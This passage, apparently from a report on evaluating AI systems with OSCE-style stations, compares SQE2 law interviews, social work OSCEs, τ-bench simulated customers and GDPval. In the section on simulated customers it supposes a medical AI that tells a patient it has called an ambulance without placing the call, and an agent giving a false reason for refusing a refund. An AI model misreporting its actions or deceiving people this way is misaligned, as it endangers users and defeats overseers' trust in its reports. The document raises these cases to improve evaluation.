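That figure covers the whole examination, and three quarters of the stations are written. The interview stations distinguished least between strong and weak candidates. On a scale from 0 to 500, candidates who passed the examination scored 62 points higher on interviewing and 93 points higher on advocacy than those who failed. The SRA takes this to mean that weaker candidates are closer to stronger ones in interviewing. It could also mean that interviewing is a partly separate ability, which a total score based mostly on written work hardly reflects.

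SQE2 has a single pass mark for all 16 stations, so candidates can make up for poor interviews with good marks at other stations. This matters more for AI than for people. A language model that wrote excellent letters and research notes could pass comfortably without being able to find out what a client needed.

Realism is a problem even in the written stations. In the *SQE Independent Reviewer Annual Report 2025*, Lé objects that candidates have no spell checker, although every new solicitor has one. He also wants the organisers to study how individual assessors mark over the years, which would help detect drift.

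### Social work and counselling

Social work schools adopted the OSCE for a different reason. Students learn largely on placements, where the supervisor who grades them has often worked closely with them for months. Bogo (2018) notes in *OSCE Adapted for Social Work* that supervisors tend to inflate these grades and often rely on the student's own account of the work instead of watching it.

In the version that Bogo and colleagues developed in Toronto, a student interviews an actor for 15 minutes, as if starting an hour-long meeting. An assessor then spends 15 minutes asking the student to explain and criticise the interview. Raters score each half on five-point scales. The assessor asks for this reflection because two students may ask the same question for very different reasons.

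An AI candidate could do well in the reflection even if its answer doesn't describe what produced its behaviour, because language models can write a thoughtful critique of almost any conversation. Examiners could use the reflection to check whether the system notices its own mistakes, but they should not let a good reflection make up for a poor interview.

The researchers tried five stations on 24 students, recent graduates and experienced social workers. The experienced workers scored highest on the interviews. Items within a station agreed closely, with an average reliability of 0.92 for the interview scale and 0.93 for the reflection scale, but reliability across the five stations was only 0.55 and 0.48. Brannick and colleagues found the same gap in medicine, and the causes are probably the same.

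The Spearman-Brown formula can convert these figures into the reliability of a single station and the number of stations needed to reach 0.80. The same calculation works for the two legal examinations:

| Examination | Stations | Reliability | One station | Stations for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social work, interview | 5 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 17 |
| Social work, reflection | 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 22 |
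| Earlier test for lawyers qualified elsewhere | 14 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 14 |
| SQE2 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 13 |

A single station is about as reliable in law and social work as in medicine, where scores on different cases usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Case specificity therefore seems to be a general feature of professional work, and testing an AI lawyer on two or three clients would be no more reliable than testing an AI doctor on two or three patients. The social work figures may overstate reliability, because the group tested was so mixed.

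Cost pushes schools toward using fewer interviews. In one Toronto course, the final assignment is a single interview with an actor. Among 125 master's students who took a one-scenario OSCE, scores were associated with later placement grades, but a number of students who did badly in the OSCE did well on placement. A single interview can't be expected to predict placement performance much better than that, and inflated placement grades would hide some of the weaker students.

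Counselling trainers use a similar method, in which they record a role-play and a rater scores it for general qualities such as empathy and for particular behaviours such as asking open questions. Google's study of psychiatric interviews was in effect a test of this kind, with psychiatrists playing the patients and an AI as the candidate.

### Simulated customers

Some AI evaluations have all the parts of an OSCE but are not called one. In *τ-bench* (2024), a language model plays a customer with a problem, and the AI system under test plays the customer-service agent. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up records, follow the company's policy and make any necessary changes. The original benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

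*τ-bench* marks an agent very differently from the way an examiner would. It has a database of orders or bookings, and each task has one correct final state. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds only if the database ends in exactly that state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer asked for, which a program checks by searching for the expected text.

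Checking what an AI system actually did catches a failure that an actor would miss. Suppose a medical system tells Alan Reid that it has called an ambulance, but never places the call. Mr Reid would hang up reassured, and an examiner reading the transcript might give full marks. The call log would show that no call was made. Any station for an AI that can book, prescribe or send messages should therefore include this kind of check.

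But the database can't show how the agent treated the customer. An agent could be rude, or give a false reason for refusing a refund, and still leave every record correct. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds a survey after each conversation, in which human or simulated customers rate the agent, much as the Glasgow clients did in Part A. *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for people, which fits the inflated scores from Google's simulated psychiatric patients.

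A later version, τ²-bench, adds telephone support. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer and the agent each have their own tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through some steps. AMIE had to do the same when it asked patients over video to press on their own abdomens.

Automatic marking depends on sound tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that even after revision the English original contains some tasks that nobody can solve and others with no single correct outcome. An agent that correctly refuses an impossible request may fail such a task. Piloting each task with competent people, as medical schools do with new stations, would find many of these faults. *J-tau* also finds that the benchmark's method of combining scores overrates some models.

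### Tests that grade a finished document

Other evaluations leave out the client. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared the work that models and people handed in on typical tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks. In October 2025 the best models were approaching the quality of the experts' work, and models have improved considerably since.

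Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better when given more context. In a solicitor's office, much of that context comes from the client, who may not know which facts matter. In a document test, someone else has already put the facts into a brief, as with the patient's history in a multiple-choice question. SQE2 includes both client interviews and document tasks because solicitors have to do both.

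| Part of the job | Acted client | *τ-bench* | *GDPval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what is needed | Yes | Yes, from a simulated customer | Mostly not |
| Earning trust | Yes | No | No |
| Acting correctly in a computer system | Only with a separate check | Yes | No |
| Producing a long piece of work | Only in a written station | No | Yes |
| Following a case for months | No | No | No |

### Which professions suit stations

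Stations work best in professions where the important encounters are short, practitioners agree on what good work looks like, serious errors become apparent before the encounter ends, and an actor can play the client.

A first interview about a will meets all these conditions. Suppose Margaret Doyle asks a solicitor to draw up a will leaving her house to her daughter. If the solicitor asks who owns the house, she says she bought it with her sister. In England, if the sisters own it as "joint tenants", it passes to whichever of them lives longer, regardless of the will. A candidate who never asks has made a serious mistake within the 25 minutes, and an actor with no legal training can record it.

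A profession sometimes has to agree on standards before it can assess people with standardized clients. When four Glasgow tutors watched the same tape in 2005, their marks for listening to the client ranged from −2 to +3 on a nine-point scale, and they argued over what "listening" meant. The later mark sheet described poor, average and excellent performances. Agreement would be harder in professions whose members disagree about more than wording, such as psychotherapy with its rival schools, and a station's marks might mostly reflect its author's school.

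Tutoring meets only some of the conditions. An actor can play a pupil who thinks that a third plus a quarter is two sevenths, and an examiner can see whether an AI tutor discovers that the pupil is adding the numerators and denominators separately. But the actor already knows how to add fractions, so the station cannot show whether the explanation would have taught a real pupil. Measuring that requires real pupils and a test some weeks later. Similarly, a station with an actor as the client cannot show whether counselling would help a real client recover.

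Designing a motorway bridge meets almost none of these conditions. The work takes years and involves many people, and a mistake in the foundations may not show until the ground settles. There is no single client for an actor to play, and a twenty-minute meeting would mostly test how confidently the candidate talks about bridges. Evaluators would learn more by giving an AI system the ground survey and having independent engineers check its calculations.

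Even so, a few moments in the project would make good stations. A contractor might ring from the site to say that the steel bars are thinner than the drawings specify, the concrete lorries are waiting and every hour of delay costs money. The engineer should stop the work until somebody has checked that the thinner bars are strong enough. A candidate that gives in to the pressure fails, and the examiner would know within five minutes.
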